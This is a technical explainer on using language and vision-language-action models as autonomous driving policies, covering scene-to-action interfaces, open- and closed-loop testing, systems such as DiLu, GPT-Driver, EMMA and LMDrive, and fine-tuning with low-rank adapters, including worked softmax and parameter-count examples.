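# Language models as driving policies and how their safety is tested

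## Driving as a decision problem and what a language model brings to it

A driving policy is the function that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does next. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built such policies from language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. They give the model a description or picture of the traffic and read a driving action from its output. The vehicle the policy controls is called the ego vehicle. Most published evidence about these policies comes from simulators and recorded drives, and how far it applies to real roads is an open question.

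### The layers of driving

Engineers usually split driving into layers. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) describes three levels of planning: the route to the destination, the manoeuvre (changing lane, overtaking, merging, crossing an intersection) and the trajectory the car should follow now, given the obstacles around it. A control layer below these turns the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands and corrects the car when it strays. The layers run on different timescales. A route may hold for an hour, while the manoeuvre layer in the architecture described in *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) picks a target position, heading and speed only about 5 seconds ahead. The car must be physically able to follow the trajectory to that target. It cannot slide sideways into a gap, for example, and *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*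 (2020) calls the classic exact planning methods impractical because they usually ignore such limits.

A driving policy can cover one or several of these layers. Formally, a policy π gives each possible action *a* a probability π(*a* | *o*) based on the current observation *o*, which might include camera images, the car's speed and the next turn on the route. The action may be a manoeuvre, a trajectory, or a steering angle with throttle and brake values. Probabilities suit the problem because several actions can be reasonable at once. For example, a driver turning left across oncoming traffic may wait, creep forward or go. The observation is also incomplete, since no sensor shows what another driver intends or what is behind a parked van. The scene changes within a fraction of a second, so the onboard computer queries the policy repeatedly. At 20 queries a second, each output has to arrive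 within 50 milliseconds.

Most policies start from imitation learning. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Developers collect N observations *o*ᵢ, pair each with an expert driver's action *y*ᵢ, and adjust the policy π to minimise the average loss (1/N) Σ L(*y*ᵢ, π(*o*ᵢ)), where L measures the gap between the policy's output and the expert's. This formula scores each moment separately and has no term for what happens after the car acts.

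### From language models to vision-language-action models

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A model can write a trajectory this way too. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) reports that an early system, *GPT-Driver* (2023), benefited from a quirk of its tokenizer, which split each coordinate into an integer and a fractional part, so the model generated the coarse position before the fine one.

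Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Applications of Large Language Models and Multimodal Large Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). Models with more parameters have tended to produce more fluent and coherent text, but they also need more arithmetic for every token, which makes it harder for a car's fixed computer to meet its deadline.

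Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on very large amounts of text. *Large Language Models for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Li, Katsumata and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a search for the parameters Φ that maximise Σ log P(*y*ⱼ | *y*ⱼ₋c, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁; Φ). This means the model should give a high probability to each token that came next in the text, given the *c* tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text by hand. People write a good deal about traffic, accidents and road rules, so some of that information ends up in the parameters. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples from a particular task. A pretrained model can also pick up a task from a few worked examples in its input, with no change to its parameters.

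A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video as well as text. A vision encoder turns each image into a list of vectors, a bridging network converts these into the form the language model uses for text tokens, and the language model processes them together with the text. It can answer a question about a photograph of a junction, but only in text.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output actions or trajectories. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) define it in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* as *a*ₜ = H(F(*x*ₜ | θ)), where *x*ₜ is everything the system receives at time *t*, including camera images and any typed instruction. F is the VLM with parameters θ, and H turns the VLM's internal representation into an action. H can be the model's ordinary text output or a separate network that computes a trajectory.

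### Modular and end-to-end systems

Engineers already had two ways of building a self-driving car before language models arrived. The older one is modular. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the usual chain, in which sensors collect data, a localisation module places the car on a map, a perception module finds the objects around it, a prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planner chooses a trajectory and a controller carries it out. Engineers can test, debug and replace each module separately, but errors in one module affect those after it. If perception labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, prediction may forecast walking speed, and the planner may send the car out in front of the bicycle. Hand-written rules also cannot cover every unusual traffic situation.

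An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping from sensor data to a trajectory or control command, and is trained for the final driving task. *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) dates the first attempt, a neural network called ALVINN, to the 1980s. End-to-end driving does not require a language model. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, as a single network that replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. They call this class of systems "large driving models" by analogy with language models, but the training material is driving data from vehicle fleets. End-to-end systems need large amounts of data, and engineers struggle to locate the cause of a failure.

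There is no sharp line between modular and end-to-end systems. UniAD, a 2023 planner without a language model, has recognisable parts for detection, mapping and prediction but trains them together to improve the final plan, and some writers call it "modular end-to-end". Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, think the label matters less than where a system keeps interfaces that people can inspect. That seems right for systems with language models too. Some use the model to choose a manoeuvre and leave the trajectory to a conventional planner, while others use it for the whole driving task.

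### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Suppose a researcher feeds a policy the camera images recorded while a person drove along the middle of a straight lane. At some moment the policy's plan puts the car 20 cm to the left of where the person drove. An open-loop test records a 20 cm error and moves on to the next image, which the camera took from the person's position, so the error does not affect the policy's next input. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car 20 cm to the left and computes what the sensors would register from there, and the policy must act from the new position.

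A good policy steers back after drifting off course. If a policy instead drifts another 20 cm every second, a car 1.9 m wide that starts in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm on each side and reaches the line after four seconds. An open-loop test could record only a series of 20 cm errors for the same policy. That would be a good result, since most of the language-based planners that Hu and colleagues tabulate on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, have average errors between about 0.2 and 0.7 m.

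The underlying problem is called covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy reaches through its own actions. Competent drivers rarely sit 60 cm off centre, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover from there, and the policy is least prepared when it most needs to be right. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of drift to explain why imitating recorded drives is not enough.

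The two tests can disagree for other reasons. Guan and colleagues point out that an open-loop test often penalises a sensible plan because it differs from what the human driver did, and that the other cars in a recording never respond to the plan. An open-loop test can also miss bad driving, since two trajectories may be equally far from the human's even though one brakes hard for no reason. Closed-loop scores have weaknesses too, because they depend on the simulator's physics, the low-level controller and partly on chance. Researchers still use open-loop tests because they take few resources, are repeatable and use real sensor data.

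Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. NAVSIM uses real recordings to score a plan for collisions, progress and comfort, but the surrounding traffic does not react to the ego vehicle. Guan and colleagues class it as non-reactive. Hu and colleagues call it closed-loop in their text but open-loop in the heading of their results table, so it is worth checking how a given paper uses these terms.

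### Why researchers tried language models

The main hope was that language models would help with rare situations. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck ahead that is about to lose its cargo. A human who has never seen this still keeps a safe distance, using general knowledge about loads and gravity, whereas a policy that learns only from driving data needs many similar examples. Pretraining on text might supply that general knowledge. Passengers can also use language to tell the car what they want ("avoid unprotected left turns"), and the system can print reasons for its actions, which earlier end-to-end networks could not do.

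Wen and colleagues tested the idea in highway-env, a simple highway simulator. Their software described the traffic in words, added a few stored examples of similar situations and had an off-the-shelf language model choose the next action. A run was complete after 30 decisions without a collision. With no stored examples, the median run lasted fewer than 5 decisions. With 40, the median rose above 25, roughly the level of a reinforcement-learning policy (one that learns by trial and error) after 600,000 practice episodes. The comparison somewhat favors the language model, because it leaves out the enormous amount of pretraining that came before the 40 examples and because the simulator gave the model a correct description of the scene. The model's general knowledge helped it learn from very few examples, but was not enough for it to drive without them.

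There is still little evidence on how language models handle rare driving situations, although handling them was the main argument for using these models. A December 2025 survey by Hu and colleagues found that the gains from language were most evident in common situations, while rare and complex ones remained a subject for research.

Researchers had doubts from the beginning, including about speed. *GPT-Driver* left inference time, the time the model takes to produce an answer, to future work, and two years later Hu and colleagues still listed answers in under 50 milliseconds as an unmet requirement. Another concern was hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible statements that are false. A driving policy that hallucinates a green light can kill someone. The reasons the model gives for its actions offer limited protection, because it generates them like any other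 text and they need not reflect what actually produced the action.

Physics is another difficulty, because a model may describe a wet bend well but be poor at estimating how many metres the car needs to stop. General-purpose VLMs learn from text and images, and their developers did not optimise them for exact distances or for how a car responds to braking. Guan and colleagues describe the difficulty as matching verbal reasoning to control measured in metres.

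### From text agents to open driving models

In July 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a VLM that output robot-arm movements, and the term "vision-language-action model" came into use. Driving systems followed within months, with *DiLu* in September and *GPT-Driver* in October. In both, other software described the scene in words, and a language model produced a manoeuvre in *DiLu* or a trajectory in *GPT-Driver*. In 2024 the models began to take in sensor data more directly. LMDrive combined camera and laser-scanner data with spoken-style instructions and drove closed-loop in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, while DriveVLM paired a VLM with a conventional planner that handled decisions that had to be made quickly.

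By 2025 the usual starting point was a VLM or language model whose weights anyone could download, and systems such as ORION, SimLingo and AutoVLA turned these into policies that output trajectories. In early 2026 NVIDIA released an open-source driving agent with simulation tools and a large evaluation dataset. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, from April 2026, reused *GPT-Driver*'s task and data but replaced OpenAI's closed model with the open-weight Qwen3 family. *Language2Drive*, an October 2026 study of whether driving VLAs follow instructions, cites two more models from that year, DriveMA and Qwen-Drive-1.0. Guan and colleagues caution that the degree of openness varies, with some groups publishing code to run a model but not to train it, and others publishing only a paper.

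### The policy and the vehicle

Safety depends on the whole vehicle system, not only the policy. The policy's output passes through at least a controller, and often a layer of checks, before it reaches the wheels. Guan and colleagues describe a system in which the learned policy proposes a trajectory and a separate monitor rejects it if it leaves the drivable area, breaks the speed limit or brings the time to collision (the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their speed and course) below a threshold. A fallback planner may then brake. These checks can make a mediocre policy safer, but they can also hide its weaknesses, or leave the car stuck or braking abruptly. Guan and colleagues therefore want developers to report how often the checks intervene and how much they reduce progress and comfort.

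A human may also be part of the system. In the supervised products that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the car performs the entire driving task, but the person behind the wheel stays responsible and must be ready to take over at once. If the same policy ran in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, its outputs would not change, but nobody would be there to catch its mistakes. A driving system is also meant to work only on certain roads and in certain speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain, which the policy does not choose for itself. Waymo, for example, opened its Austin service inside a mapped boundary and widened the boundary as operating data came in.

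## How a traffic scene enters the model and a driving action comes out

A car's sensors produce images, laser scans and speed readings, and its actuators need a steering angle and a throttle or brake value. A language model works with neither, so a driving system built on one needs one interface for input and another for output. These interfaces affect how fast the system responds and what kinds of mistakes it makes, and they determine which facts about the traffic can reach the model.

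### A description in words and a manoeuvre as the answer

The simplest interface uses text for both input and output. In Wen and colleagues' *DiLu*, a program reads each nearby vehicle's position, speed and acceleration and fills them into standard sentences. These sentences go into the prompt, the full text the model receives, along with an explanation of the task, a driving intention (by default, to drive safely and avoid collisions), the available actions and some stored examples. The program chooses the examples by converting the scene description into a vector and finding the stored descriptions with the most similar vectors. The language model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number for one of five meta-actions, or coarse manoeuvres: speed up, slow down, keep speed, change left or change right. A lower-level controller then works out the steering and braking.

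The software that reads the model's answer needs it to end in a single whole number. The prompt specifies this format, but the model can still write "4, or 1 if the car behind brakes", or reach its length limit before giving a number. The software then has no action to carry out. It can query the model again or fall back on a default such as keeping the current speed, which may be the wrong action.

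DiLu took 5 to 10 seconds to make each decision, including the response time of OpenAI's service, although it made one decision per second of simulated driving. This only works if the simulator pauses while the model computes. A real car at 30 m/s would travel 150 to 300 m in that time.

### Trajectories written as text

A model can also write the trajectory itself. In *GPT-Driver*, the language model receives a text prompt instead of camera images. The prompt lists the objects detected by another system, UniAD, and their predicted movements. In one published example, an adult is at (-1.21, 6.78), meaning 1.21 m to the left of the car and 6.78 m ahead, and is moving to (-1.29, 10.48). The prompt also gives the car's speed, its acceleration, its positions over the past 2 seconds and the goal, "RIGHT". The expected answer lists the important objects, gives a meta-action and ends with six coordinate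 pairs, one for every half second of the next 3 seconds, which software converts from text to numbers.

The prompt in the same example gives the car's velocity as 1.46 without a unit. The figure appears to be in metres per half second, because the car was 1.46 m further back half a second earlier, which means it was moving at about 2.9 m/s. A model can learn this convention from training examples, but someone who read only the prompt would probably assume metres per second. The expected answer is also inconsistent, because it describes the manoeuvre as a right turn at constant speed, but the gaps between its waypoints grow from 1.1 m to 1.9 m, so the car would be speeding up.

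GPT-3.5 could not produce usable trajectories from worked examples alone. At most five examples fit into the prompt, and the planned trajectories on nuScenes had an average error of 3.17 m relative to the human drivers' and a collision rate of 5.3%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.84 m and the collision rate to 0.44%. UniAD had a larger error (1.03 m) but a lower collision rate (0.31%) than the fine-tuned model.

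*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the same name, built at Waymo on Google's Gemini, that has no separate perception system. The model receives video from cameras around the car, and only the route command ("go straight") and the car's own recent motion are given as text. In one example, the car is moving at about 4 m/s, and the model outputs 25 points for the next 5 seconds, starting at "0.83, 0.01" and ending at "31.83, 0.22". Training it to predict these points requires only recordings of where the car went next, with no human labels. When prompted, the same model can list the vehicles or lanes it finds in the images, also as text.

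Hwang and colleagues considered special tokens for positions but chose ordinary text because it reuses more of what the model learned in pretraining. Text makes the answer longer, however. Twenty-five points contain 50 numbers, and if each number takes three tokens (the whole metres, the decimal point and the centimetres), the model has to run at least 150 times for one trajectory. A version of EMMA they optimised for speed, with shorter outputs and no written reasoning, produced 3 trajectories a second, or one every 333 milliseconds, which is still far above the 50-millisecond limit.

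EMMA also cannot use laser or radar data, and it processes at most four video frames at a time, so it has little memory of earlier events. Hwang and colleagues show EMMA planning to pass too close to a motorbike and missing a distant oncoming vehicle in one frame, just as the car was about to move left. It detected the vehicle in the next frame.

Text coordinates can also describe a motion that no car could follow. In the EMMA example, the points are 0.2 seconds apart, and three consecutive ones lie 4.73, 5.84 and 6.95 m ahead. If the model got one digit wrong and wrote 6.84 instead of 5.84, the car would have to travel at 10.6 m/s for 0.2 seconds and then at about 0.6 m/s, a deceleration of roughly 50 m/s². Good tyres on a dry road allow about 10 m/s². A program that checks only the format would still accept the faulty answer.

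The way these models learn numbers makes such slips more likely. As in pretraining, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. If that token is "23", the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on "24" or "93". A conventional planner trained on distance would incur a loss about 70 times as large for 93 as for 24.

*OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps text coordinates as output but changes the input. Perception networks, first trained to detect and track objects, give the language model one vector for each road user and further vectors for the map and the whole scene. The developers aim to make the model less likely to hallucinate objects, which they consider a particular risk when a model processes an image without dividing it into separate objects.

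### New tokens for movements

Another option is to extend the model's vocabulary. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) clusters short vehicle movements into 2,048 typical ones and gives each its own token, which stands for a change in position and heading (Δx, Δy, Δθ), such as "5 m forward, 0.2 m left, turn 3° left". The model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, receives four frames from each of three cameras, a navigation instruction and the car's recent motion, and outputs a sequence of action tokens. Starting from the car's current position, software builds the trajectory by applying each movement from where the previous one ended.

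The argument for this design is that waypoints written as text can be physically impossible. Each action token comes from a cluster of real vehicle movements, so a single step is always plausible, but two steps in a row can still be impossible together, such as one at 15 m/s followed by one at 5 m/s. A wrong action token also moves every point after it, whereas a wrong number in a list of coordinates displaces only one point. If an early token turns the car 3° too far, the planned path is 1.6 m off to the side after 30 m, about twice the gap between a centred car and the lane line.

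A fixed set of movements can only approximate a real trajectory and may leave out rare movements. *AutoVLA-D* (2026) describes a scheme with separate tokens for forward motion, sideways motion and turning. Each set covers the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data in 256 equal steps, so the sharpest swerves fall outside it. New tokens also have no meaning from pretraining, and some may appear too rarely in training for the model to learn them well.

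*AutoVLA-D* compared text coordinates with action tokens as outputs of the same 4-billion-parameter model on NAVSIM. Text coordinates did better as the final answer, however the tokens were built, but action tokens helped as a first draft. When the model wrote the trajectory in action tokens and then again as text, its score rose from 88.5 to 90.6 out of 100. A first draft in text coordinates raised it only to 89.0, so the longer output explains little of the gain. On NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic images, the action-token draft cut the collision rate from 68% to 39%. The average open-loop error on nuScenes was 0.30 m with and without the draft.

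Action tokens also make a plan easy to edit. The system in *Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* searches a finished plan for unsafe tokens, looks for safe ones nearby and regenerates the rest of the trajectory around them.

### A separate network for the trajectory

A second network can also compute the trajectory from the vectors inside the language model. Shao, Hu and colleagues, in *LMDrive*, give a detailed account of such a system:

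1. Four cameras and a laser scanner record the scene, and a vision encoder combines their data into about 400 vectors per frame. Some of these describe the area around the car as seen from above, one describes the traffic light, and a few relate to the path ahead.
2. Carrying out one instruction can take hundreds of frames, which would overwhelm the language model. A component called a Q-Former therefore compresses each frame to four vectors.
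3. A language model with 7 billion parameters processes these vectors together with an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". Its own weights stay fixed.
4. A small network turns the model's output vectors into waypoints and a signal for whether the car has completed the instruction.
5. Two standard feedback controllers, one for steering and one for speed, make the car follow the waypoints.

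Performance depended heavily on how the vision encoder was trained. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The full system scored 36.2 out of 100, but the score fell to 16.9 when Shao and colleagues skipped pretraining the vision encoder on tasks such as detecting objects.

SimLingo, a 2025 system for the CARLA simulator, works in a similar way. A small network converts the language model's output vectors into two sets of points, one for the path and one for the speed along it. The literature classifies these systems inconsistently. The *AutoVLA* paper by Zhou and colleagues first lists LMDrive and SimLingo with EMMA, as models that write actions or waypoints as text, and later counts them among models that predict internal action tokens. The second description of LMDrive is closer to what its developers report.

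A separate network can produce all the points of a trajectory at once and avoids misread text. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) uses this approach to save time. Its trainable vectors draw information from the model in parallel and become the trajectory. *DriveGPT4-V2* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) converts camera images and the vehicle's state directly into low-level control signals.

A simple output network has trouble when there are several good answers. Suppose half of the drivers in the training data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If the network outputs a single path and is trained to reduce its average distance from the drivers' paths, a path through the middle, which hits the obstacle, can score as well as one on either side. A diffusion network avoids this by starting with random numbers and removing the randomness in several steps, guided by the language model's vectors,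 to produce a trajectory. Different starting numbers can lead to a path on the left or the right.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the most prominent open examples of trajectory generation combined with written reasoning. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters and takes images from four cameras at four moments. In one of NVIDIA's published examples, the model returns a trajectory for passing a construction site, along with the explanation "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters. Of these, 32 billion belong to a model that processes text, the car's past motion and video from up to seven cameras. The other 2 billion form the action expert, a diffusion network that turns the large model's internal representation into a trajectory. NVIDIA's sample code runs the diffusion network for 10 steps.

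NVIDIA reports an average error of 0.911 m over 6.4 seconds for Alpamayo 2 Super on 1,434 difficult recorded scenes. This figure is for whichever of six trajectories was closest to what the human driver did. In a car, the software cannot know in advance which one that is, so it has to choose by other means. The cause of a bad trajectory is also harder to find here than with text coordinates, because people cannot read the vectors that pass between the two networks.

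### A slow language model and a fast planner

Since large models are slow, some systems use them only for decisions that stay valid for a few seconds. DriveVLM popularised this split, and Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageMPC*, adopted it. Their fast component is a model predictive controller. Many times a second, it looks for the sequence of accelerations and steering angles with the lowest cost over a short period, applies the first of these and starts again. The cost has three parts:

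C = C_track + C_action + C_safety

The cost term C_track grows as the car strays from a reference path, and C_safety grows as its distances to other vehicles deviate from a desired safe distance. C_action penalises jerky control and departures from a preferred action. GPT-3.5 receives the scene as text and picks the reference path from three candidates. It also marks which vehicles matter, selects a range for acceleration and steering whose midpoint becomes the preferred action, and sets the weights of the cost terms. For example, when the car has to turn left across oncoming traffic, GPT-3.5 selects stopping as the preferred action and raises the weight on it, so that waiting gives the controller a lower total cost than following the path.

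In simulated emergencies with a sudden obstacle, the controller alone had 8 collisions and the combined system had 3. At junctions without traffic lights, collisions fell from 2 to 0, but crossing took about 37% longer.

The controller always produces motions that its model of the car allows, and it keeps working while the language model computes. But its goals can be out of date. At 25 m/s, the car travels 75 m in the 3 seconds after a decision. A less obvious weakness is that when the language model marks a vehicle as irrelevant, the system sets that vehicle's data to zero before the controller computes its safety cost. In one of Sha and colleagues' examples, the language model marks a vehicle waiting to turn left as irrelevant. If that vehicle pulled out, the controller would not react until the language model's next decision, so in this design the controller is not an independent check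 on the language model.

Developers of newer systems complain that DriveVLM's two parts are separate networks, which adds to the training effort and makes it hard to train the whole system for the final driving task.

### Scoring a fixed list of answers, with a worked example

A language model can choose an action without writing anything. Software gives it a prompt that stops where the answer would begin and reads the scores the model assigns to a fixed list of answers. This takes one pass through the network, and the result is always on the list. Here is a prompt for a motorway merge, in the style of DiLu but with invented numbers:

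> You are driving at 24 m/s on a slip road that ends in 200 m. The motorway lane is on your left. Vehicle A is in that lane, 50 m ahead of you, at 29 m/s. Vehicle B is in that lane, 15 m behind you, at 29 m/s. Vehicle C is in that lane, 120 m behind you, at 29 m/s. Drive safely and avoid collisions. Actions: 0 change left, 1 keep speed, 2 change right, 3 speed up, 4 slow down. Answer with one number.

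The network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software keeps the five scores for the tokens "0" to "4" and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). The exponential makes each value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the five values add up to 1.

| Action | Score *z* | exp(*z*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 change left | 1.8 | 6.05 | 20.1% |
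| 1 keep speed | 1.2 | 3.32 | 11.0% |
| 2 change right | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 3 speed up | 0.9 | 2.46 | 8.2% |
| 4 slow down | 2.9 | 18.17 | 60.5% |

The software picks the most probable action, "slow down". Suppose the controller responds by braking at 2 m/s² until the next decision, one second later. The car slows from 24 to 22 m/s and covers 23 m, which leaves 177 m of slip road. Vehicle B covers 29 m and is now 9 m behind. The next prompt contains these new values. A sensible policy would let B pass in the next few seconds, then speed up and merge into the long gap in front of C.

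The software picks the most probable answer. If it instead drew an answer at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots usually do with their next token, it would change left in front of B one time in five. Over three decisions in a row with the same probabilities, the chance of at least one such lane change would be 49%.

The 60.5% is the share of probability that "slow down" has among the five permitted tokens, not the probability that slowing down is safe. The model may have given most of its probability to tokens outside the list, perhaps to the first token of "Brake hard", and the softmax over five scores does not show this. If the right response is missing from the list, such as driving onto the hard shoulder to avoid a crash, the model cannot choose it. For answers longer than one token, the software has to multiply the probabilities of their tokens, which tends to put longer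 answers at a disadvantage.

### Positions that the simulator supplies

The merge decision depended on the sentence about vehicle B. Without that sentence, the nearest vehicle behind in the description would be 120 m away, and changing left would be the sensible answer. The model could give that answer with high confidence and in the correct format, and the car would start to move in front of vehicle B, which is 15 m behind and approaching at 5 m/s, leaving 3 seconds to collision.

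In many experiments with text prompts, this kind of omission cannot happen. Wen and colleagues took the vehicle data for DiLu straight from the simulator, which stores the exact position and speed of every car. A real car has to estimate these values from its sensors, and it may not detect B at all if a lorry blocks the view. Even if it detects B, its estimate of B's speed is uncertain. If the car measures B's position twice, half a second apart, with an error of up to 0.5 m each time, the speed could be wrong by up to 2 m/s, and the time to collision could be anything from 2.1 to 5 seconds. Real tracking software combines many measurements and usually does better, but the text "15 m behind you, at 29 m/s" does not show whether the values are exact or a rough guess.

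Shao and colleagues connected LMDrive directly to the sensors partly because a language model that has only a description of the scene cannot notice when the perception system has missed something. GPT-Driver's tests reflected this problem more realistically than DiLu's, because GPT-Driver's object list came from UniAD's estimates, but the tests were only open-loop.

A text description of a traffic scene can be accurate and still omit important facts. DiLu's descriptions include positions, speeds and accelerations, but not other drivers' intentions or the state of a truck's cargo. A model with all the necessary general knowledge could therefore still fail to react to the loose load in Wen and colleagues' own example.

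A short description has the advantage of looking the same wherever the data come from. Wen and colleagues filled DiLu's memory with examples from CitySim, a collection of real vehicle movements filmed by drones, and the system drove better in the simulator than it did with no examples. This suggests that driving experience in text form can transfer between settings, as long as the descriptions are accurate in each.

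Perfect information is less of a problem if a system uses it only in training. The demonstrations for LMDrive came from a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data, and DriveGPT4-V2 learned from a second language model that received extra information about surrounding objects. In both cases the finished policy has to drive with its own sensors, so its test results reflect its perception errors. DiLu's results don't reflect such errors, so they are best read as a test of how well a language model chooses manoeuvres when it is given correct facts.

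## Fine-tuning on recorded driving with low-rank adapters

Pretraining gives a language model general information about traffic but little practice in producing waypoints or manoeuvre numbers. Developers therefore train it further on recorded driving, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a scene, in whatever form the model receives it, with the desired output, which is what a competent driver did there. Many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

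### Where the examples come from

One source of training data is human driving logs, which need no manual labels. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct Large Language Models to Drive like Humans*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a million scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of human driving that comes with a simulator. Varied examples helped more than a larger number of them. In a smaller trial, 300,000 unrelated moments produced a better planner than 20,000 scenes of 16 consecutive frames each. The second set was slightly larger, but consecutive frames, half a second apart, were nearly identical.

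A rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data can also serve as the expert, as it did for LMDrive. For DriveGPT4-V2, Xu and colleagues recorded 350,000 samples of such an autopilot driving through eight CARLA towns and kept 300,000 after removing redundant ones and those where the autopilot was stuck. Collecting data this way is inexpensive and can cover any weather, but the trained policy learns the program's habits. The autopilot may also brake for a pedestrian whom the policy's cameras cannot see, in which case the policy's input contains no reason for the braking label.

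A larger language model can also write the labels. In *Fine Tuning a Large Language Model for Tactical Decision Making*, a Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis carried out at Volvo's truck division, Zhao and Wang (2025) simulated a lorry on a three-lane motorway. Once a second, a DeepSeek model received the traffic data, chose a target speed, a time gap to the vehicle ahead and whether to change lanes, and gave a short reason. Fifty runs produced 5,000 decisions. The students planned to check only a limited number by hand, so the labels are about as good as DeepSeek's driving.

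### Token loss and trajectory loss

If the policy answers in text, fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. For an observation *o* and an expert answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

L_token = −Σ log π(*y*ᵢ | *o*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

In the earlier motorway merge example, the model gave "slow down" 60.5% and "change left" 20.1%. With the five permitted answers as the whole vocabulary, the loss is −ln 0.605 = 0.50 if the expert slowed down and −ln 0.201 = 1.60 if the expert changed left. An update raises the score of the expert's answer and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. As with wrong digits in a coordinate, the loss does not depend on which wrong answer gets the probability, so putting probability on cutting in front of another car raises the loss no more than putting it on a harmless alternative.

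If a separate network outputs numbers, the loss can measure distance directly, for example as the sum of the absolute differences between planned and recorded positions. Xu and colleagues add four such terms, for target speed, steering angle, future positions and points along the route. Only the speed and angle control the car. The other two terms are meant to improve training, and they raised the driving score from 60 to 63. Other developers square the differences, which makes a 2 m error count 100 times as much as a 20 cm error instead of 10 times.

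### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. A layer multiplies an input vector *x* by a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. Full fine-tuning can change every entry, so it learns an update Δ*W* with *dk* numbers. LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, freezes *W* and builds the update from two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

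*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where the rank *r* is much smaller than *d* and *k*. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together have *r*(*d* + *k*) entries. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The layer's output becomes *Wx* + (α/*r*)*B*(*Ax*). *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, and *B* turns those into a correction to the original output. With a rank *r* of 16, for example, every correction is a mixture of the same 16 vectors. The method works if the new task needs changes in only a few directions.

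Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the product *BA* is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. If *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *W*′, the gradient is (α/*r*)*GA*ᵀ for *B* and (α/*r*)*B*ᵀ*G* for *A*. The first step therefore changes *B* but not *A*, because *B* is zero. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

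The constant α scales the correction. A common choice is a rank of 16 with α = 32, which multiplies *BA* by 2.

Low-rank adapters mainly save memory. In a common setup, each trained weight takes about 16 bytes, because the software also stores a gradient, a high-precision copy and two running averages for it. A frozen weight takes 2 bytes. Computing time falls much less, since every example still passes through the whole network.

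### Counting the parameters of an adapter

For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 494 million parameters and 24 layers, and it represents each token as a vector of 896 numbers. Each layer has an attention step that combines information from different tokens. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix mixes the results. To save memory, the model has 14 query heads but only 2 key heads and 2 value heads, each 64 numbers wide, so the key and value matrices each produce only 128 numbers per token.

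With a rank of 16 on all four matrices, the count is as follows:

| Matrix | Size (*d* × *k*) | Frozen weights | Adapter weights, 16(*d* + *k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 896 × 896 | 802,816 | 28,672 |
| Key | 128 × 896 | 114,688 | 16,384 |
| Value | 128 × 896 | 114,688 | 16,384 |
| Output | 896 × 896 | 802,816 | 28,672 |
| One layer | | 1,835,008 | 90,112 |
| All 24 layers | | 44,040,192 | 2,162,688 |

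The adapter has about 2.2 million parameters, or 0.44% of the model. Adapting only the query and value matrices, as Zhao and Wang did in their larger models, would halve that number. At 16 bytes per trained weight, full fine-tuning of this model takes about 7.9 GB of memory, while training the adapter takes about 1 GB for the frozen model plus 35 MB for the adapter. Both figures exclude the intermediate results that training also holds in memory, whose size depends on input length.

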